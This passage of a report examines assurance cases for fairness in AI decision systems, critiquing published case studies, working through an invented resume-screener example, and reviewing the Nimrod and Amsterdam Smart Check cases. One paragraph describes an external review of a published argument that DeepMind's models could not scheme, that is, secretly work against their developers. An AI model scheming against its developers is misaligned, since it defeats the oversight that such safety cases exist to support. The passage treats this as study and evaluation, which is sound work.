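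The difference of 0.2 percentage points is very small. The paper does not explain exactly what the percentages count. They cannot be the share of tenders on which the reviewers disagreed, because 2.8% of 200 is 5.6, which is not a whole number. If each tender counted once, 200 tenders would be too few to show with 95% confidence that a rate near 2.8% was below 5%. An average over many scores could be more precise, but a reader would need to know how many scores there were and how strongly they were related to judge this.

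The 5% threshold is also ambiguous. The researchers describe testing whether the new process is worse than the old one by more than an allowed margin, but they compare the threshold with the new process's total inconsistency. If 5% were the allowed margin, the AI could raise inconsistency from 3% to 8% and still pass.

Lee and colleagues write that they measured "fairness deviation", but the case study neither defines this measure nor gives a result. It also does not name the groups of suppliers they compared, if any. They conclude that the new process matches or improves on the old one in consistency and fairness, but the published evidence supports at most the claim about consistency.

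### What agreement between reviewers can show

Agreement with human reviewers cannot fill this gap, because reviewers can share a prejudice. Suppose 20 of the 200 tenders come from firms owned by members of an ethnic minority, and 10 of those 20 deserve to pass. Two prejudiced reviewers reject all 20 and agree about every other tender, so their inconsistency is zero. An AI with the same prejudice agrees with them every time. An AI that correctly passes the 10 good tenders disagrees with them on 5% of the tenders, so it scores worse on this measure than the prejudiced AI.

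If two reviewers often give the same tender very different scores, the outcome depends on who reads it, which is also unfair. High agreement is still evidence against this narrower kind of unfairness, as long as the reviewers work independently. In the pilot system, however, the AI gives its assessment and reasons to the remaining human. If that person reads them before scoring the tender, agreement may rise because the human defers to the AI.

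The direction of the disagreements would be more informative. If the AI usually scored minority-owned firms lower than the human did, and other firms higher, that would be a reason to investigate. The agency could also run a matched-input test by changing only the names of the firm and its directors. A third option is a form of blind relabelling. People would score anonymised tenders, and the agency would measure the AI's errors against those scores and compare the errors between groups.

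### Bias in a model that never saw past decisions

Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o the tender and the scoring criteria in its prompt. They chose not to train it on past tenders, arguing that training on old decisions would have introduced bias and inflated its agreement with human reviewers. Both concerns are reasonable. A model trained to copy past scores would probably agree with similar reviewers, so the agreement would be weak evidence of independent judgement.

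But this choice removes only one source of discrimination. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on a vast amount of other text and then trained it further. The hiring tests by Gao and colleagues found racial preferences in several models that the researchers had not trained on any employer's decisions, which shows that a model can discriminate without having seen the organisation's own records. Those tests covered different models and a different task, so they do not show that GPT-4o treats suppliers unfairly.

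The scoring criteria can also reproduce past decisions. A rubric that awards points for previous government contracts favours firms that earlier reviewers selected, whatever the AI learned in training. An assurance case could reasonably claim that the AI did not learn from the agency's past decisions, but a claim that it is free from bias would need tests of GPT-4o with the actual prompt and criteria. The agency would have to repeat those tests if the supplier changed the model, which Lee and colleagues recognise can happen outside the user's control.

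### How the attempts compare

The table shows how far each attempt got.

| Attempt | Tested a real system? | Found a fault? | Changed a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer and colleagues, hiring example | No | No | No |
| Hauer, hospital placements | Examined software in development; published no fairness tests | Missing functions | Guided the remaining development |
| Reisinger and Wazir, three teams | Worked with real teams; published no results | Not reported | Not reported |
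| Alan Turing Institute, mental health pattern | No | No | No |
| PRAISE, robo-taxi | No | No | No |
| Kaas and colleagues, hypertension | Examined a research model; published no fairness tests | Choices that needed justification | Not reported |
| Sabuncuoglu and colleagues, financial news | Yes | Low accuracy on Indian news and a confident error | Recorded the error as a risk |
| Lee and colleagues, tenders | Yes, on synthetic tenders | No | Recommended adoption |

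The hospital case is the most likely to have changed a system, because it gave the developers a list of functions to add. The financial news case produced the clearest evidence of a fault, but it was a demonstration, and no investor was deciding whether to use the model. The tender case came closest to a decision about real use, and it ended with a recommendation to adopt, without a published fairness result.

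None of these publications gives error rates or selection rates by sex or ethnic group, and none reports checking the labels for bias. So they provide some evidence that writing an assurance case helps a team notice missing requirements, but hardly any that it helps them find discrimination a model has learned from its data.

AEQUITAS's *Introduction and background* describes a project that changed course without an assurance case. Its developers wanted to help emergency doctors recognise signs of abuse, and decided against a model that would classify cases. Instead, they used language models to extract rules from clinical manuals, had the rules validated, and turned them into a checklist of five questions. None of the assurance cases above led a team to abandon its model, but anyone writing one should consider that option before collecting evidence for the model they already have.

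Confidentiality makes it hard for one team to learn from another, as the hospital case shows. Hauer suggests a public challenge in which several teams write assurance cases for the same difficult task, such as matching applicants to jobs, and improve on each other's arguments. The organisers could make the challenge more informative by supplying a model with a planted bias, then counting how many teams exposed the bias and how many concluded that the model was fair.

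## Combining the evidence in one assurance case

An assurance case about learned discrimination needs the error rates and label checks that the published cases left out. The imaginary resume screener can show how to combine them. Its figures are invented, but a large employer could collect real figures of every kind it uses.

### The top claim

The top claim covers the London office's use of version 3 of the screener to shortlist applicants for developer posts during 2027. The claim is that the shortlisting rate for suitable women will be no more than five percentage points below the rate for suitable men, and that the screener will not mark anyone down for a sign of their sex unless the job justifies it. Without the second part, a screener could penalise graduates of women's colleges and still meet the limit by favouring other women.

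The claim covers one kind of position because an average over many positions can hide adverse impact in some of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million real applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and about 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on their group by American legal standards. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would explain. No single employer's assurance case would detect this problem.

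The claim also covers only sex, because the test may include too few women from some ethnic groups to support a five-point limit for them. The case should state that the claim does not cover ethnicity, so that nobody assumes it does.

### Setting the limit

The employer should choose the limit before it sees any results and express it as a number of people. If 1,000 suitable women apply in a year, a gap of five percentage points means that 50 fewer of them are shortlisted than would be at the men's rate.

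The limit also determines how large the test must be. To have a good chance of supporting a five-point limit, the employer needs roughly 1,000 suitable applicants of each sex. If half of all applicants are suitable, two assessors must each read 4,000 resumes, which takes more than 1,300 hours in total at ten minutes a resume. With only 200 suitable applicants of each sex, the tightest limit the employer could realistically support is about ten points. An employer that cannot run the larger test should claim a ten-point limit, or ask the vendor to run a test for several customers with similar applicants.

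### Five supporting claims

| Claim | Evidence | Limit fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Label: "suitable" means able to do the job, for women as for men | Blind verdicts from two assessors, checked with a paid work test | The gap stays within five points after correction for suitable people whom the assessors overlooked |
| Data: the people in the test resemble those who will apply | Comparison of experience, career gaps and other inputs | At most 25% of the women who apply have a career gap |
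| Proxy: the screener does not rely on unjustified signs of sex | Proxy search, matched-input tests and a search for better models | Every input that costs suitable people more than two points has a job-related reason, and no equally accurate model has a smaller gap |
| Gap: suitable men and women have similar chances | Test on 1,000 suitable applicants of each sex | The upper end of the 90% confidence interval is below five points |
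| Monitoring: the employer will notice a large change and act | Quarterly checks and a rehearsal | The checks detect a 15-point gap nine times in ten, and someone acts within two working days |

### The gap and the label

To support the gap claim, the employer runs version 3 on past applicants whose resumes the developers never used. It shortlists 780 of the 1,000 suitable men and 770 of the 1,000 suitable women. The gap is one percentage point, with a 90% confidence interval whose upper end is about four points. The warrant is that the test used the same version and cut-off that the office will use, so the screener would treat the same resume the same way in 2027.

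The strongest defeater is that the assessors may have overlooked suitable women more often than suitable men, perhaps because the women's resumes understated their experience. If the screener rejected these women too, the test would count the rejections as correct.

To investigate, the employer pays 300 men and 300 women whom the assessors marked as unsuitable to take a blind-marked work test. Suppose 15 of the men (5%) and 18 of the women (6%) pass. If the assessors marked 1,000 people of each sex as unsuitable, they probably overlooked about 50 suitable men and 60 suitable women. If the screener shortlisted a fifth of these overlooked people, the corrected rates are (780 + 10)/1,050, or 75.2%, for men and (770 + 12)/1,060, or 73.8%, for women. The gap grows to 1.5 percentage points, and the upper end of its interval rises to just under five points.

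The label claim therefore only just passes. If 30 of the women had passed the work test instead of 18, the upper end would have been about seven points. The warrant is that people who pass the test could do the job. The employer can check this by giving the test to its current developers.

### Applicants who differ from the test group

The warrant for the data claim is that a rate measured on past applicants predicts the rate for new applicants if past and new applicants are alike in whatever affects the screener. In the test, version 3 shortlisted 80% of suitable people without a career gap and 60% of those with one, regardless of sex. Career gaps appeared on the resumes of 10% of the suitable men and 15% of the suitable women, which produces the overall rates of 78% for men and 77% for women.

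The strongest defeater is a change in who applies. Suppose the office starts advertising to parents returning to work, and the share of suitable women with a career gap rises to 40%. The screener would then shortlist 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 80%, or 72%, of suitable women. The difference between men and women would be six percentage points, even though the screener had not changed.

The employer can remove this defeater by restricting the top claim to periods when at most 25% of the women who apply have a career gap. At that level, the expected difference is three points. The employer can check the share every week, because calculating it doesn't require knowing which applicants are suitable.

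### Proxies and less discriminatory models

The same figures are a problem for the proxy claim, because a career gap reduced people's chance of reaching the shortlist by 20 points even though the assessors had judged all of them suitable. The employer might reply that the input improves the predictions because, among all applicants, people with a gap are less often suitable. That justification is weak if another model predicts equally well without the input.

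American courts consider such alternatives in disparate impact cases. Even if an employer shows that a practice serves the business, a plaintiff can win by pointing to another practice that serves it equally well with less disparity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains that such alternatives often exist because equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are suitable for a job, and two screeners each wrongly reject 40 of them. One rejects 10 men and 30 women, and the other rejects 20 of each. If both make the same decisions about unsuitable applicants, they are equally accurate, but the gap in true positive rates between men and women is 20 points for the first and zero for the second.

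According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a developer who makes some effort can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model than the first one, but finding the least discriminatory model is difficult. Laufer and colleagues prove that no efficient method is likely to solve the search problem in every case, though they argue that this should rarely prevent a useful search. In some of their experiments, randomly generated alternatives reduced the disparity on new data without reducing performance. A developer can also compare different types of model, as *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) does for mortgage lending.

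The developer has to confirm any improvement on fresh data. Laufer and colleagues point out that, if no two applicants are identical, a rule that singles out each person can be perfectly accurate on one dataset and have no disparity on another, yet be useless for new applicants. They conclude that a less discriminatory algorithm cannot be defined by numbers alone, and that a court also has to judge whether a proposed alternative is reasonable. One consideration is whether the alternative is much more complex than the original, since simpler models tend to work better on new people.

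For the screener, the employer could commit to training 200 alternative models, including some that don't use career gaps as an input. It would choose the best model using one group of labelled applicants and confirm the result on another. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives a procedure for establishing that a search was sufficient, which addresses the objection that training more models might have produced a better one.

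The strongest defeater for the proxy claim is an equally accurate version that ignores career gaps. If the search finds one, the employer should switch to it, even though version 3 stayed within five points. The employer would then have to name the new version in the top claim and repeat the tests. If every alternative makes clearly more mistakes, the search removes the defeater. The case should then record how much accuracy the employer would lose by ignoring career gaps, so others can judge whether that loss justifies keeping career gaps as an input.

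### Monitoring and stop rules

Each quarter, assessors who don't know the screener's decisions judge randomly sampled new applicants until they have found 150 suitable men and 150 suitable women. The employer sets an alarm to trigger when the measured gap reaches eight points. A real gap of 15 points would set it off about nine times in ten. If the real gap stayed at one point, there would be a false alarm about once in 14 quarters.

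The strongest defeater is a smaller, lasting gap. If the real gap is seven points, the alarm has about a one in nine chance of not going off all year. A second alarm, set at five points for the year's combined results, would catch such a gap nearly four times in five, but only at the end of the year.

The stop rules say what follows from each event.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor or the employer changes the model, its inputs or the cut-off | Suspend the screener until the gap and proxy tests have been repeated |
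| More than 25% of the women who apply have a career gap | Repeat the gap test on recent applicants within a month |
| The quarterly gap reaches eight points | Within two working days, have people review every rejection, and look for the cause |
| The alarm sounds in two successive quarters, or the annual gap reaches five points | Withdraw the screener |

The warrant for the monitoring claim is that a named person will follow these rules even when the office is busy. The employer can test this by planting a gap in the monitoring data and counting the days until somebody acts.

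### When two kinds of evidence conflict

In its first test, the screener shortlisted 80% of suitable men and 64% of suitable women. Suppose the employer had also swapped men's and women's names on 2,000 resumes and found that no decision changed. That result would not offset the 16-point gap.

*Assurance 2.0*, by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, offers a better way to weigh such results. Evidence is useful only if it helps to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure of its weight compares the probability of the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if the claim is false:

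(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The result is positive for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. If the screener never reads names, swapping them changes nothing, whether or not the gap is within five points. The probability of a clean result is then 1 in both cases, so the clean test has zero weight for the gap claim. It has more weight for the narrow claim that the screener ignores names. If a clean result has a probability of 0.95 when that claim is true and 0.1 when it is false, the measure is 0.85/1.05, or about 0.81.

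The two results are therefore compatible. The name test supports part of the proxy claim, and the 16-point gap is a rebutting defeater for the gap claim. The first test, which found the gap, included only 150 suitable people, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 31 points. The employer should test more applicants and look for proxies other than names.

Conversely, the proxy claim can fail even when the overall rates are equal. A screener might take points off for the word "women's" and add points for something else that is common among women, so that the rates balance. The women who lose points may not be the ones who gain them, so the screener could still reject some women because of their sex, and equal overall rates would not justify those rejections.

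### Defeaters and confidence in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to the hazards that safety engineers search for and record. A team can deal with a defeater by showing it is unfounded, or by changing the system or the case so that it no longer applies. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI, marks the affected part of the argument as unsupported if the defeater remains after investigation.

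Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be too. The screener's case does not meet this standard. All five supporting claims could be true while the real gap drifted to seven points for several months, because the monitoring claim covers only the detection of a much larger gap. The employer could reword the top claim to say that the gap is within five points at the start of 2027 and that the employer will act promptly if a large one appears. Until then, it could add an unsupported claim that reads "something missing here", as *Assurance 2.0* suggests.

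Estimating confidence in each claim can help to locate weak points. If the employer were 95% confident in each of the five claims and the claims were independent, its confidence in all of them would be 0.95⁵, or 77%. But the claims are not independent, because the label, gap and monitoring claims all rely on the same assessors. It is safer to add up the doubts. Five doubts of 5% come to 25%, so the confidence in all five claims is at least 75%.

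An employer should be wary of giving its board such a figure. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study of 12 methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases, all of which could produce implausible results. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods, and only two had used one on a real system. Some worried that managers would trust a number that had no basis in reality.

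Under Assurance 2.0, a case is good enough when the team has addressed every doubt it identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. The team may leave lesser doubts unresolved, but only if it has examined each one and decided to accept it.

### Recording the doubt that remains

Gohar and colleagues propose a record card for each defeater, which includes the rationale, the underlying assumptions and the severity. They consider a written rationale especially important when a team dismisses a defeater, because a reviewer can then check the reasoning. A card for the screener might look like this:

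| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Defeater | Women who declined the work test may be more able than those who took it |
| Rationale | 200 of the 500 women invited declined, and many mentioned childcare |
| Assumption | Those who declined would have passed at the same rate |
| Severity | High, because a pass rate of 10% instead of 6% would defeat the label claim |
| Status | Open; the head of recruitment accepts the doubt until June 2027 |
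| What would remove it | Similar results from a shorter test that people can take at home |

Such cards can also make a weak case look thorough. One method that Diemert and colleagues describe scores a case by how many of its defeaters the team has resolved. A team that resolved 19 trivial defeaters but left the twentieth, prejudiced labels, unexamined would score 19 out of 20.

There is also no agreed point at which to stop searching for defeaters, and several of the practitioners complained about this. For the screener, a workable rule might be to stop when a new reviewer who has not read the cards finds only defeaters that are already on them.

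### Whether authors find their own faults

People writing an assurance case may look for support and overlook problems. Searching for defeaters is meant to prevent this. Twelve of the 19 practitioners had used defeaters and generally found them valuable. One worked for an organisation that had already written safety cases for several releases of a product. When it first searched for defeaters, it found about 25 previously unnoticed problems, around 12 of which were hard to fix.

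This evidence is encouraging but limited. It is one person's recollection, the researchers recruited people from their own professional networks, and nobody measured how many of the problems an ordinary second review would have found.

Outside reviewers can help too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined a published argument that Google DeepMind's models could not scheme, meaning secretly work against their developers. Two reviewers each took a separate branch of the argument and listed its defeaters, then criticised each other's work. The review found an incomplete top claim, missing warrants and unresolved defeaters. These faults show that a leading company can publish a case with serious gaps, but not that its models could scheme.

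All 19 practitioners used some kind of review, but only five described checking every step of the reasoning. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which studies language models as reviewers, explains that human reviewers often have to extract the argument from the documents, and that authors tend to assume reviewers know the system as well as they do. Gohar and colleagues note that existing software tools mostly check a case's structure, such as whether every claim leads to evidence, and do little to assess the evidence itself.

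Kaas and colleagues recommend explaining the link between evidence and claim so that a lay reader can follow it. Former applicants could then review the screener's case, and they may notice things that engineers miss. *Assurance 2.0* also suggests writing a countercase, so the employer could ask a separate team to argue that the screener discriminates. That team would need only one strong defeater to succeed.

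### The Nimrod safety case

An assurance case can also become a formality. In September 2006, Britain's Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft, XV230, in Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, found that the aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that he also found the case "riddled with errors" and that it "missed the key dangers". The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise.

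An employer could make the same assumption about a screener that hundreds of other companies use.

Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. On this view, the fault was in how people did the work. In a later lecture, Haddon-Cave (2017) said building a safety case can be tedious or rewarding, depending on one's attitude. But an organisation cannot rely on everyone having the right attitude. The interviews by Diemert and colleagues suggest the danger persists. Twelve of the 19 practitioners said people write assurance cases to comply with a standard, regulation or contract. Only six had used an assessment of confidence in a case to support a decision to deploy a system.

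Stop rules are a better safeguard because they require the employer to act on the case's findings. The employer should also list every change made because of the case, such as removing an input or retesting a group. If the list is still empty after a year, the screener may have had no faults, but it is more likely that nobody looked hard enough for them.

### Who chooses the limit

The employer can use statistics to work out how many applicants it needs to test a five-point limit, but not to decide whether it is acceptable for 50 suitable women a year to miss the shortlist. That is a moral choice, though a table of claims and limits can make it look technical. To address this, Burr and Leslie argue that the people affected should help build the case. They consider this necessary for its moral legitimacy and a protection against "ethics washing" (using talk of ethics to improve an organisation's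 image). Staff representatives and former applicants could propose the limit for the screener, and the employer could publish their reasons and any objections.

Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check, its welfare-fraud model, shows that consultation may not be enough. The city carried on after its Participation Council asked it to stop. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. In an article on the Pulitzer Center's website, one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, says that what counts as bias or justified profiling is a political or ethical question that "you cannot put into a checkbox".

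A written limit still has the advantage that people can see it and object to it. But consulting people makes the limit more legitimate only if they can change it or reject the system.

### Smart Check

With hindsight, the five claims can be applied to Smart Check.

The label claim would have failed first, before the city trained the model. The city admitted that the label was subjective, and neither its register entry nor the journalists' reports mention any blind relabelling of the training cases. Reviewers could have relabelled a few hundred of the 3,400 past investigations without seeing the applicants' nationality or the original verdict. This would probably have cost little compared with the roughly €500,000 the city estimates it spent on the project.

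The data claim would have failed at the same time, because the share of cases worth investigating was far higher in the training data than among ordinary applicants. A limit on this difference could have made the city reconsider its cut-off before the pilot.

The city's decision to leave out postcodes and nationality would have given the proxy claim some support. But in May 2022 the city found that the first model was biased against people with non-Western nationalities, which was a strong reason to suspect that other inputs were acting as proxies.

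Those results would also have defeated the gap claim. The reweighted model might have met the claim for nationality, but the city had not tried to correct the gap between men and women, and it had not checked for a gap affecting parents. The city claimed in the Algorithm Register that treatment was more equal on "almost all" sensitive characteristics, but an assurance case would have required it to name and justify the exceptions. The gap claim would have failed again in the 2023 pilot, when gaps appeared in the opposite direction.

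The monitoring claim would have had the strongest support, since the city measured the pilot's errors and then ended the project. But without a stop rule agreed in advance, the people involved disagreed about what the results meant. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to improve the model.

It is also unclear whether the city could still compare the model with its caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so no comparison was possible. However, the Pulitzer Center's article says a person reviewed the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city lost the evidence it needed to judge whether returning to caseworker screening would be an improvement.

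An assurance case might not have stopped the project. The city had already run bias tests, completed a human rights assessment, and obtained approval from the consulting firm Deloitte and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission. Officials who believed in the model could have recorded the subjective labels as an acceptable doubt and continued. To prevent this, the city would have needed a rule that training could not begin until the claim about the labels had passed, and a reviewer outside the project with the power to enforce that rule.
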